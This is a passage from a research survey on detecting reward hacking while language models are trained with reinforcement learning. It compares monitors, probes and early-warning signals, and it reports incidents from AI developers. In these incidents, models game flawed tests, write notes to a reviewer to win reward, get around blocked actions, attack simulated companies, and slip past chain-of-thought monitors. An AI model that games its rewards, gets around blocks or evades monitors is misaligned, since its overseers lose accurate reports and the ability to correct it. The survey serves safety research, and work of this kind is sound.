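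The agents dated the change more accurately than they explained it. In one run, the planted exploit was self-praise in health answers. The detection agent using Qwen3.5-397B dated its onset to within one step but described it as a formatting template. Claude Code with Haiku put the onset 302 steps too early and reported that answers were getting longer, which may well have been true but was not the planted exploit.

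Repeating a search may not expose such an error. In repeated trials on four of the runs, Claude Code with Opus gave dates that typically varied by only about 7 steps, even though its average date for the layout was 180 steps too early. The fixed monitor without scores gave dates that varied by about 160 steps, so its three detections are weak evidence of how it would do on another attempt.

Small samples probably do not explain why the fixed monitors missed three exploits. In the run with favoured phrases, 60% of answers contained one of the phrases by step 111, so a sample of three answers from a later step would usually have included at least one such answer. A friendly closing line looks normal in a single health answer and becomes suspicious only when a reader notices that most answers have started to end that way. These monitors never compared answers from different steps, so they could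 easily miss that change.

### After the run or during it

The detection agent read logs from finished runs, a task Wang and colleagues describe as offline and retrospective, although they note that it can also run alongside training without slowing it down. The agent's date of step 86 for the favoured phrases was close to the reference, but it came after the run had ended and so gave no lead time.

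To raise an alarm during a run, the agent would have to search the log repeatedly, using only the steps completed so far. This would be harder because comparing early and late checkpoints works best once the exploit is common. An early version of the agent, built on another language model, compared little more than the first and last checkpoints of one run and dated onset at step 631 instead of step 116. Agents allowed only a few tool calls also tended to place onset near the end of the run. In both cases, the agent could recognise the exploit once it was obvious but did not find when it began.

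Cost would not be a serious obstacle. One search cost about 5 cents on average with Qwen3.5-plus, so searching every 20 steps of a 600-step run would cost about $1.40 in total. False alarms could be a bigger problem than cost. If each search had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, 30 searches would produce at least one false alarm 79% of the time.

The agent's real false-alarm rate is unknown because all six runs in the comparison contained an exploit. Wang and colleagues had two other runs in which the planted exploit did not emerge, and models trained without any bonus. Those logs would have been useful controls. The reference dates also come too late to show whether the agent could find an exploit while it is still rare.

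### Changing the answer to test the score

A monitor can also test why an answer scored well by changing the answer and scoring it again. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, do this for models trained against a language-model judge. For each answer, they produce five versions with a different format, such as bullet points instead of paragraphs, and five versions with different wording in the same format. If F is the average fall in score after the format changes and C is the average fall after the wording changes, the test computes

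G = F / (F + C + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. An answer counts as an exploit if G exceeds 0.6.

In one of their examples, an honest summary lost 0.08 points when its format changed and 0.15 when its wording changed, which gives a G of about 0.35. An exploiting answer lost 0.31 points with a new format but gained 0.12 with new wording. Its G is about 1.6, although Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1. A gain from new wording can also make G negative. If F were 0.10 and C were −0.12, the answer would pass even though its format had raised its score.

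The researchers call the wording changes "content" changes but require those versions to keep the original meaning. The test therefore compares sensitivity to format with sensitivity to wording, and does not directly measure whether the score depends on the quality of the content.

They combine this test with two other detectors and report 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall on 1,200 human-labelled examples. Those figures are identical to the result for summaries graded by GPT-4, the best of eight combinations of task and judge. Another table in the paper gives overall precision of 71.7% and recall of 75.2%, which seem more representative.

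About 17% of the labelled examples were exploits, but the share would be much lower early in a run. If 1% of episodes were exploits, only about one flag in nine would be correct, given a recall of 78.6% and the reported false-positive rate of 6.2%. The monitor could still be useful if its operators look for a rise in the share of episodes it flags.

The test also depends on knowing what kind of feature to change. On its own, it caught 76% of exploits that relied on format but only 11–18% of confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations, which remain appealing in any format.

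### The claimed warning of three checkpoints

Akter and colleagues report that their alarms came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. Those alarms came from one of the other detectors, which tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. With GPT-4 as the judge, that correlation fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth. The detector raised its alarm at checkpoint 4 with GPT-4 and at checkpoint 3 with a Llama judge.

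However, their protocol uses checkpoints 1 to 5 for calibration and allows no alarms until checkpoint 6, so a monitor that followed it could not have raised either alarm. If people noticed the decline at checkpoint 7, three checkpoints after the GPT-4 alarm, an alarm at checkpoint 6 would have given them one checkpoint of warning instead of three.

The warning ends when people prefer the model's answers less than half the time. An exploit could become dominant before or after that, so the length of the warning also doesn't measure lead time, the number of steps before dominance. The correlation detector needs human ratings throughout the run, while the protocol requires them only during calibration. A team that already collects ratings at every checkpoint has a fairly direct measure of the true reward and may not need a stress test to detect a drop in it.

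The results for game-playing and simulated robots give no independent support for stress tests. Akter and colleagues report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 labelled episodes. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same figures for the same number of episodes, but attributed them to six detectors. None of these was a stress test, and at least two need the true reward.

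### How early the reasoning earns the reward

An exploit is often easier than the task it replaces. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), who are not the group that built CHERRL, use this difference in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* to detect exploits that a model does not mention in its reasoning. Their method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer immediately, and records the average reward at each point. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of the reasoning the model was allowed to use.

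In an invented example, the cuts come after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the reasoning. A model that works through a problem might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, for a score of 0.32. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.94. The second model may write just as much reasoning, but it does not need most of it to earn a high reward.

The researchers planted two flaws in mathematics problems. The first put the correct answer in the prompt, disguised as a problem number, and the second made the grader accept any negative number. Models learned to exploit both flaws without mentioning them. One model solved a counting problem normally, then put a minus sign before the result. Another made a mistake in its working that happened to lead to the leaked answer.

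The team tracked two models across training checkpoints, one with access to the leaked answers and one without. The TRACE score rose sharply when the first model began to exploit the leak and stayed flat for the second. Neither the length of the reasoning nor the distance from the starting model distinguished the two. Polynomaly's approach may be unreliable within a run, because legitimate learning moved the policy about as far as the exploit did.

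A response counts as an exploit if its score exceeds the starting model's average. Developers don't have to name the exploit, but they have to assume that the starting model isn't already using it. The threshold could also produce many false alarms while an exploit is rare, because some of the starting model's honest responses must score above its average. If training makes a model keep reasoning long after it has found an answer, the scores of honest responses will rise too.

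In a separate test, the researchers leaked answers in about a quarter of the training problems, divided the responses into two groups by TRACE score, and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model identified the problem numbers as the leak, but could not do so when a chain-of-thought monitor had formed the groups. TRACE can therefore help identify a flaw as well as detect it, although real flaws may leave less obvious patterns.

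The study does not establish a lead time. In the main mathematics comparison across checkpoints, the researchers began testing detection only after the exploiting model's reward had passed the honest model's. In programming, the exploit was already present at the first checkpoint they tested. TRACE also fails when there is no reasoning to cut. One small model exploited a programming flaw by skipping its reasoning, so neither TRACE nor a chain-of-thought monitor could assess it.

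### Where chain-of-thought monitors become unreliable

In the mathematics comparison across checkpoints, TRACE reached an F1 close to 1, while a chain-of-thought monitor with 72 billion parameters levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE stayed around 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor remained below 0.1. The mathematics monitor relied mostly on logical errors in the reasoning. Such errors may become rarer as training improves a model's reasoning, and Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that exploits by stronger models were harder to detect.

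The exploits that models learned fastest were among the hardest for the monitor to catch. The researchers compared a directly leaked answer with leaks that required a small calculation, such as "3x3+3" instead of "12". Models learned to exploit the direct leak within a few steps and took longer with each additional calculation. The 72-billion-parameter monitor could catch the leaks that required calculation because the models wrote out their work, but it often missed the direct leak. A monitor that does well on elaborate exploits may therefore miss simple ones, which models learn faster and which leave less time to react.

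Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, found a similar weakness in seven finished models. They added an irrelevant detail to a task, such as a remark about an airline's labour practices, and checked whether it changed the model's choice. When the prompt told the model to act on the detail and hide this, a monitor detected 60–94% of the changes. When the detail appeared only in passing, detection fell by 41–46 percentage points in two of the four types of task, fell by 11 points in a third, and hardly changed in the fourth.

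Duzan and Stickland told the monitor exactly which detail to look for, which made detection easier. Even so, asking models to concentrate on practical factors cut detection of passing details from 16% to 5% in one type of task, though the details still influenced the models' choices. When models needed several steps of reasoning to use the detail, detection rose from 12% to 51%. An exploit learned in training may resemble a detail mentioned in passing more than an instruction to hide something. But these experiments don't follow models through training, so they can't show whether a monitor gets worse during a run.

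If the monitor's recall falls during training, the estimated onset date can be badly wrong. Suppose the exploit rate rises from 2% to 10% while recall falls from 60% to 12%. Ignoring false alarms, the monitor flags 1.2% of episodes before and after, so CUSUM would detect no change. Researchers can check for this by measuring recall at several checkpoints, for example by replacing a leaked answer with a wrong one and seeing whether the model copies it. This check works only for flaws they already know about.

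Penalizing a model during training when a monitor flags its behavior can teach the model to evade the monitor, so developers should keep a monitor meant for measurement out of the reward.

### Which monitor for which exploit

| Monitor | Needed beforehand | Cost | False alarms | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy distance | A trusted policy | 5–32 episodes per suspect policy | Common on some tasks, where ranking was near chance | Not tested |
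| Log-searching agent | A log with scores and grading criteria | About 5 cents per search with Qwen3.5-plus | Not tested | None, because it searched finished logs |
| Fixed chain-of-thought monitor | Written reasoning and a description of reward hacking | About 0.3 cents for 48 answers | Not measured in the CHERRL runs | None, because it judged finished runs |
| Stress test | A guess at which features matter, and labelled examples for the threshold | Ten extra versions per answer, or about 2% of training time | About 6% of honest answers | Not measured separately |
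| Correlation with human ratings | Regular human ratings | Mainly human labour | Not measured separately | Three checkpoints claimed, before a visible decline in quality |
| TRACE | Written reasoning and an honest starting model | Several forced answers at each cut | Not given as a rate | Not measured |

TRACE is the most promising of these methods for mathematics because it does not require a description of the exploit and its score changed when cheating began. It seems less suited to open-ended writing, where a model may need little reasoning to add a rewarded phrase. For writing, stress tests are a better fit if the developers can guess which feature matters; otherwise, the log-searching agent is.

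How fast the exploit spreads also affects the choice. The favoured phrases spread through the health answers so fast that a search every 20 steps could miss most of their rise. The three-part layout spread slowly enough for several searches and for a person to check their evidence. Because developers don't know in advance how fast an unknown exploit will spread, they could run a check that takes little compute on a few answers at every step, and start a full search whenever its score rises. Researchers could measure how much warning this gives by replaying the CHERRL logs one step at a time, including those from runs without an exploit.

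## Tests of warning signals taken before an exploit is visible

A monitor that reads episodes cannot find an exploit until the policy has used it at least once. If the network's internals or the model's answers to test questions changed earlier, developers could get a warning while the exploit rate is still close to zero. Several groups have looked for such signals by testing a series of checkpoints from the same run.

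### Dating chess concepts inside AlphaZero

The approach has a precedent in chess. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) traced when a network acquired ideas that human players use. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learns by playing against itself, without seeing human games. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The researchers trained it for a million steps.

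They examined the checkpoints with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to calculate a fact about the input from the network's activations, which are the numbers that one of its layers produces. If z stands for a layer's activations and c for the value of a concept, such as how freely a side's pieces can move, the probe is

c ≈ w·z + b,

where the researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit known examples. McGrath and colleagues used up to 100,000 positions from human games for each concept and tested the result on 30,000 others. They fitted a separate probe for each layer of each checkpoint but kept the positions the same, so any change in accuracy had to come from the network.

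Many concepts became easier to detect with probes starting at about step 32,000, and the network's opening moves changed in the same period. For the first 25,000 steps, the network gave every opening move roughly the same probability. By step 60,000, it put 80% of the probability on four standard replies to a common first move, up from 20%. The probes therefore showed when the network was learning rapidly, but they gave no clear warning beforehand.

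At about step 16,000, before the network adopted standard openings, its evaluation began to depend on which side had more pieces. But an observer could not have predicted from this which openings it would adopt. In one well-known position, two of four training runs ended with a strong preference for one reply and the other two for another, even though concepts had developed very similarly in the two runs that the researchers probed.

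### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe of a chess network can show that a layer holds information in a form that a simple formula can use. The network did not create this information, because the board position already contains all of it. The network may not even have had to learn to put it in that form, since probes could read a plain count of each side's pieces from the raw input and from every layer throughout training. McGrath and colleagues therefore compared their results with probes fitted to the input alone and with probes fitted to random numbers.

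A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the concept to choose moves, because the probe may have detected something else that usually accompanies the concept. One way to check is to change the relevant activations and see whether the moves change. McGrath and colleagues discuss this test but did not run it in their probing experiments. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the network lacks the information, since the network may store it in a more complicated form.

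The need for labelled examples is a bigger obstacle for exploits, which, unlike chess concepts, usually have no name in advance.

### Estimating a rate too low to count

In April 2026, EleutherAI published an attempt to estimate the exploit rate itself while it was still very low. Random sampling usually needs tens of thousands of answers to find an exploit that occurs in one out of 10,000. Importance sampling can reduce that number. The researchers take the opening words of the model's reasoning from another source that favours exploits, let the model finish the answer, and then correct for having used unlikely openings. The estimate is the average, over all the samples, of

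E · p(y) / q(y),

where y is the opening, E is 1 if the finished answer uses the exploit and 0 if not, p(y) is the probability that the model would have written the opening itself, and q(y) is the probability that the other source would.

Suppose the model opens by discussing a weakness in the tests only 0.02% of the time, while the other source does so 40% of the time. Ten samples with openings from the other source might include four that discuss a weakness, two of which lead to exploits. Each exploit is weighted by 0.0002/0.4, or 0.0005, so the estimated exploit rate is (2 × 0.0005)/10, or one in 10,000. Estimating a rate that low by sampling the model directly would take many thousands of samples.

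The method fails if the model usually reaches the exploit in some other way. Suppose the model also opens with an ordinary remark half the time, and 1% of those answers use the exploit. The true rate is then 0.51%. If the other source writes that remark only once in 10,000 attempts, ten samples will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be about fifty times too low. The formula is still correct on average because the remark gets a very large weight when it does appear, so most estimates are too low and a few are far too high.

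### Reasoning interpolation

Good openings must lead to exploits and be something the model might plausibly write. To produce them, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on coding questions followed directly by exploiting answers, with no reasoning in between. When this "donor" reasoned before answering, it still exploited the flaw in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning generally showed an intent to do so. Fine-tuning had not directly changed the donor's reasoning, so the style stayed close to the original model's. EleutherAI used the first words of this reasoning as openings, a method it calls "reasoning interpolation".

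At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the donor led to an exploit 4.1% of the time and had an average log-probability of −15.8 (about one in seven million). Openings from a donor in the Qwen family led to exploits almost as often, but the model was far less likely to write them (−44.5). Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average log-probability of −28.8 and led to exploits only 0.5% of the time.

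EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS-20B on examples of exploits, using supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, partly because fine-tuning gave a more predictable learning curve. In its earlier reinforcement-learning runs, Qwen models had learned to exploit very slowly. EleutherAI then measured exploits of types absent from the training examples. Each test problem had a planted flaw and a hint about it.

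### Poor estimates with an informative trend

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were about 60 to 100,000 times too low. EleutherAI acknowledges that a low estimate therefore cannot show that an exploit is too rare to matter. At the last three checkpoints, the estimates exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a rate.

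The slope of the early estimates was more useful. For each type of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a line to these estimates and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%, which it did in six of 16 cases. The AUROC was 0.90 with estimates up to checkpoint 5 or 6 (54 of the 60 possible pairs ranked correctly) and 1.00 with one more checkpoint. The same calculation gave only 0.82 with openings from the Qwen donor and 0.52 with those from Claude.

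The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. Eight of the ten negative cases came from control training on unrelated data, so the slope may mostly have distinguished a model trained on exploits from one that was not. The other two came from the exploit-trained model, and a random ordering would place that model's six positive cases above both of them one time in 28. EleutherAI says it cannot conclude anything with confidence from two cases.

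A comparison with simple counting would also have helped, because the measured exploit rate rose tenfold between checkpoints 1 and 6, and for some types counting exploits might have provided the same warning. But an early signal would be most valuable for the four types in which EleutherAI saw no exploits before checkpoint 25. The average estimate for those four rose from almost zero at checkpoint 1 to 0.007% at checkpoint 6, then fell by a factor of about 800 by checkpoint 15, so a slope fitted to two or three of these points could easily be misleading.

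It is also unclear whether the trend would hold in reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on exploits trains a model towards them at every step. In reinforcement learning, the policy must first produce an exploit by chance, so the signal might stay flat until then. The training recipe also matters. Deng and colleagues found that the same starting policy could reach dominance at very different times under different recipes.

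### The early exploits looked accidental

EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, the reasoning behind 35 of the 56 exploits contained no such word. By checkpoint 44, this was true of only 32 of 192. A word search can miss exploits that the model describes in other terms, but the drop is large. Most early exploits seem to have come from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce code the flawed test accepted.

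This helps explain the low estimates, because the donor's openings led the model towards deliberate exploitation, which was not yet how it usually arrived at an exploit. The rising trend probably reflected how close the model was to exploiting flaws on purpose. A monitor that searches the reasoning for signs of intent would also miss many of the first exploits, since they were usually not deliberate.

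### Three abilities measured by direct questions

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, by Beigi, Jin and Huang, tracks how deliberate exploitation develops during actual reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on contest problems with flawed tests. The model could pass the tests by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, by ending the program early, or by changing a configuration file. An answer counted as an exploit if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

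The researchers propose that such training teaches a model three abilities, which they call PRIME after the paper's title. The model learns to assess whether a solution is correct, to predict whether the flawed tests will accept it, and to explain how a wrong solution could pass. At every checkpoint, they showed the model the same problems and submitted solutions, including known exploits, and measured each ability with a direct probe, which is a single question to the model. Two other language models scored the replies from 0 to 5. Human reviewers agreed with about 92% of the scores when these were reduced to high or low.

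The team also looked for the abilities in the activations. The table shows when each signal passed its threshold.

| Ability or behaviour | Signal in the activations | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing correctness | Step 22 | Step 27 |
| Predicting what the tests accept | Step 43 | Step 47 |
| Explaining how a wrong answer passes | Step 96 | Step 103 |
| Exploit rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row | Step 164 | Step 164 |

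The date when the model began assessing correctness should be treated with caution, because the scoring guide rewards a clear, well-justified verdict even if it is wrong. At step 40, after the score for this ability had passed its threshold, the model's reasoning still treated 82% of the known exploits as correct solutions. That share fell to 14% by step 200. The model may have learned to give clear verdicts well before it could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

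Whether the signals came first also depends on what counts as the start of exploitation. In one of the paper's examples, the model was already using the always-equal object at step 40 and treated the solution as correct. Its ability to explain exploits passed the threshold 63 steps later. As in EleutherAI's experiment, accidental exploits seem to have come before deliberate ones, so the signals came before the exploit spread but not necessarily before it first occurred.

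### How well PRIME forecast exploitation

For forecasting, Beigi, Jin and Huang combined the three measures into one score, the share of known exploits on which the model's replies scored at least 4 for all three abilities. The score reached 0.35 at about step 124, some 40 steps before the exploit rate was consistently above 25%. The rate was still only about 40% at step 180, so the exploit became dominant more than 55 steps after the signal. The researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, but found the same order of events with nearby thresholds.

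The exploit rate reached 25% sooner after higher scores. It typically took about 20 steps or fewer after a score of 0.55, about 40 or fewer after a score of 0.35, and more than 60 after a score of 0.15.

The PRIME score and the exploit rate both rise during training, so they could be correlated for that reason alone. The researchers therefore grouped 200 checkpoints by current exploit rate and PRIME score. The table shows each group's average exploit rate 20 steps later.

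| PRIME score | Current exploit rate below 5% | 5–15% | 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Among checkpoints with an exploit rate below 5%, those with high PRIME scores went on to exploit about seven times as often as those with low scores. This is the best evidence that a signal adds information beyond a count of exploits. But the group includes checkpoints at 0.1% and at 4.9%, and an exploit at 4.9% is much closer to becoming dominant. If the high-scoring checkpoints were mostly near the top of the range, a careful count could have predicted much of the difference. Comparing checkpoints with nearly equal exploit rates would show whether the score adds information. The 200 checkpoints are also not independent tests, because neighbouring checkpoints from the same run resemble each other.

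A high PRIME score does not always mean that exploitation is about to spread. In the switching experiment described earlier, the score stayed at about 0.73 even after training on the true reward had suppressed the exploit. A score that high would ordinarily predict that the exploit would take over within 20 steps, but it did not do so until the flawed reward returned. The score seems to measure whether the model can exploit a flaw, while whether it will also depends on the reward.

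The same score also does not imply the same exploit rate in every model. Llama 3 8B Instruct finished training with the highest score, 0.82, and an exploit rate of 48%, while the 14-billion-parameter model finished with 0.78 and 65%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a score of 0.10 and an exploit rate of 8%. A developer would therefore need earlier runs of a similar model to convert a score into a forecast.

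### Activation vectors and a causal test

To find each ability in the network's activations, the team recorded them after the network had read a question but before it began to answer. For each ability, they subtracted the average activations for low-scoring replies from the average for high-scoring ones. The signal is a checkpoint's position along the resulting vector.

These vectors separated high-scoring from low-scoring replies with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.86 on a type of exploit the researchers had left out when building the vectors. This matters for monitoring because a signal that detects only one type of exploit would miss new ones.

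However, the researchers built the vectors from the step-200 checkpoint, when most of the exploitation had already developed, and applied them to earlier checkpoints. A developer watching a first run would not yet have that checkpoint. The activation signal also preceded the direct questions by only four to seven steps, which matters little if evaluations are widely spaced.

This study included a causal test, unlike the AlphaZero probes. Removing the activations' components along the three vectors lowered the exploit rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Accuracy on coding problems without the flawed tests fell only from 61% to 59%. The intervention also made partly correct solutions that passed the flawed tests less common and ordinary failures more common. The researchers therefore treat it as evidence that these directions influence how the model responds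 to tests, not as a way to prevent exploits without affecting other behavior.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor that can use activations to flag an answer before the user sees any text. Flagging an answer early doesn't show that the signal appears early in training.

### The self-internalisation gap

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a warning signal that requires no example of an exploit. The researchers trained models to answer medical and science questions, and another language model checked each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In two of the four main runs, the grader was GPT-4o-mini, which often gave credit that stronger models refused. For example, it might accept an answer that met only one of two requirements in a criterion.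 The researchers did not plant these errors.

To calculate the gap, the researchers put the rubric in the model's prompt and sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then compared how probable the model found those answers without the rubric and with it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it.

If the averages are −0.75 without the rubric and −0.60 with it, the gap is −0.15. As the model learns to give such answers without being shown the rubric, the gap should move towards zero.

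In all four runs, the correlation between the gap and the reward assigned by a panel of three stronger models was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, the gap came closest to zero partway through training and then levelled off or reversed, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. This closest point was within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward.

The gap is therefore a useful signal for stopping a run, but not an advance warning. When measurement began, the panel already unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the weak grader had newly credited, and this share rose to 65%. A developer also cannot recognise the best checkpoint until later ones turn out worse. The study has only one run per setting.

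The gap is based on the rubric, so it can also miss flaws in the rubric itself. With a stronger grader, the gap kept improving to the end of training. Yet when the panel judged the medical answers without the rubric, it preferred those from before training on 78% of questions. The trained model's answers were more complete, which most of the criteria rewarded, but they were less accurate and much less concise.

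### What each signal needs in advance

Some measures require no description of a strategy. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) estimates one of these, the local learning coefficient, which measures a policy's complexity by how expected reward varies around its current parameters. The agent had to reach a piece of cheese on a grid. During training, it first moved up and left wherever the cheese was, then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese when it could, and finally went straight to the cheese. The coefficient rose sharply as the agent changed strategy. It could help date a switch that nobody had described, but the experiment does not show a rise before the switch.

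| Signal | Needed in advance | Tested on an exploit nobody planted? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes in AlphaZero | A definition of each concept and labelled positions | No, the study was not about exploits |
| Importance sampling with reasoning interpolation | Working examples of the exploits to forecast | No |
| PRIME questions | A set of solutions that includes known exploits | No |
| PRIME activation vectors | Scored replies and a late checkpoint | No |
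| Self-internalisation gap | The grading rubric | Yes, but the exploitation was already common |
| Local learning coefficient | No description of the strategy | No, the study was not about exploits |

EleutherAI's method needs the most specific knowledge, because EleutherAI trained the donor on the same types of exploit it wanted to forecast. PRIME's questions are more general, and its vectors transferred to a type of exploit that was not used to build them. But that exploit was in the same coding environment, where the researchers had planted all three flaws. A harder test would be to build the vectors in one environment and apply them during training in another, on flaws the researchers had not yet found.

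## Reports from AI developers' own training runs

Most of the warning signals and monitors described so far were tested on small models with flaws planted by researchers. The largest reinforcement-learning runs happen at a few companies that do not publish their training logs, so outsiders learn about exploits in those runs mainly from what the companies choose to disclose. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveys many of these disclosures. The disclosures leave little doubt that exploits emerge in large runs, but few include a training step or an exploit rate.

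### Anthropic's 2% threshold

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, is the disclosure most like the controlled experiments. They trained models on coding tasks from the environments Anthropic uses to train the models it releases. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first training step in which more than 2% of episodes contained a successful exploit.

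The researchers gave the models information about the exploits, through the prompt in one setting and through earlier training on synthetic documents in the other. An onset date from such a run therefore measures how quickly training amplifies an exploit that the model already has information about. Without that information, a model might take far longer to find the exploit or never find it, as the control run in *Countdown-Code* suggests.

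Models that learned the exploits also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research, according to Rogero's summary. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. With a stated rule for dating the exploit's onset, researchers know which checkpoints to compare. If the other behaviours differ between checkpoints before and after onset, the exploit is a plausible cause, although the model's general abilities also grow over the same steps.

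The amount of warning a 2% threshold gives depends on how the exploit grows. In the earlier 1,000-step example, an alarm at 2% would leave about 6 steps under plain policy gradient, 69 under GRPO with very large groups and 423 under the replicator equation. The rule also counts only successful exploits, so a model could make many failed attempts before the exploit's official onset.

Outsiders cannot rerun the original experiment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes how a team without Claude's weights or the details of Anthropic's environments tried to reproduce both settings. Such a replication can test whether the general effect occurs elsewhere, but not Anthropic's account of when it emerged.

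### Training on 80 exploitable environments

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on what happens when exploits are common throughout training. The researchers trained a model in the company's large Opus class on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable. Monitoring had caught models exploiting some of these environments in real runs, and reviewers had found flaws in the others.

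The resulting model, called Hacker-Opus, learned to exploit the flaws and then behaved much worse in simulations of cyberattacks. In one simulation based on a real attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face, it attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's production models never did. The checkpoint Hacker-Opus was trained from made no unauthorised attacks in any of the simulations.

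This is good evidence that flaws in real training environments can have serious effects, but it doesn't show the exploit rate in an ordinary run, because the researchers chose the environments for their flaws. Comparing the first and last checkpoints also doesn't show when the change happened. The researchers could run the same simulations on checkpoints in between to see whether the attacks began soon after the exploits or much later. Training the starting checkpoint for equally long on repaired versions of the 80 environments would help separate the effect of the exploits from that of more training.

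Qi and colleagues found that ordinary behavioural tests barely revealed the problem. Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when a task had no clear grader. A developer who ran only those tests, even on every checkpoint, could have missed the change.

### Exploits found by reading the model's reasoning

In March 2025, a team at OpenAI led by Bowen Baker, who had also led the hide-and-seek study, published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. The team found exploits during training by examining the models' written reasoning. Rogero reproduces one excerpt in which a model wrote that the tests only call the main function and check what it returns, so its plan was to return success immediately when the input is empty.

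That excerpt is strong evidence of a deliberate exploit, but a single episode doesn't show how many others used the exploit or when it first appeared. Reading the reasoning can also miss accidental exploits, like the early ones in EleutherAI's experiment.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, tended to exploit its rewards, but Anthropic did not detect this until late in training, as it acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). We therefore know roughly when the exploit was discovered but not when it began, and it may have been common for most of the run.

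A graph from Alibaba's Qwen team, which Rogero also reproduces, comes closer to a record over time. It plots the score on a set of software problems against training steps, with and without a rule that blocks certain shortcuts. The step at which the two curves separate can show roughly when the shortcut begins to raise the score, though separate runs can also diverge by chance. When the team blocked some actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, its agents tried other commands to get around this. A count of the blocked actions alone could therefore fall while the agents kept looking for the same shortcut.

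### Three days of training undone

The most precisely dated exploit Anthropic has reported comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. The model had apparently learned this in environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer, but it was also doing it on other tasks. It also added excessive disclaimers to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before these habits emerged, and changed the environments.

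The rollback places the change within a three-day interval, which is much more precise than "late in training". But Anthropic gives no exploit rate for the beginning or end of that interval, and does not make clear whether a scheduled check or a chance reading revealed the notes. Anthropic could measure the missing rates by searching saved episodes for answers that address a reviewer when the prompt mentions none.

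Anthropic had expanded its monitoring from a few classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge each one that the system flagged. Exploits and configuration errors began to arrive faster than staff could filter or fix them.

In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included exploits, broken tasks and configuration errors. This planned measurement gives the share of environments with problems, not the rate at which the model exploited them. Suppose that 10% of environments have problems, that half of those problems are exploitable flaws, and that the model exploits them in 20% of its attempts. If every environment supplies the same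 number of episodes, the exploit rate across the run would be 1%. Under other plausible assumptions, it could be several times higher or lower.

Even the share of flawed environments is uncertain. Anthropic found that its detectors had missed some flawed environments and that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left other flawed environments in training longer.

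### Rates that Anthropic measured afterwards

Anthropic published rates from production runs in a later assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. One concern was "biased reasoning", in which a model recognises a constraint, argues its way around it and then acts against it. The company had not tracked this behaviour closely before the incidents, but afterwards it used a language model to classify training episodes from five models.

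| Model | Early in training | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
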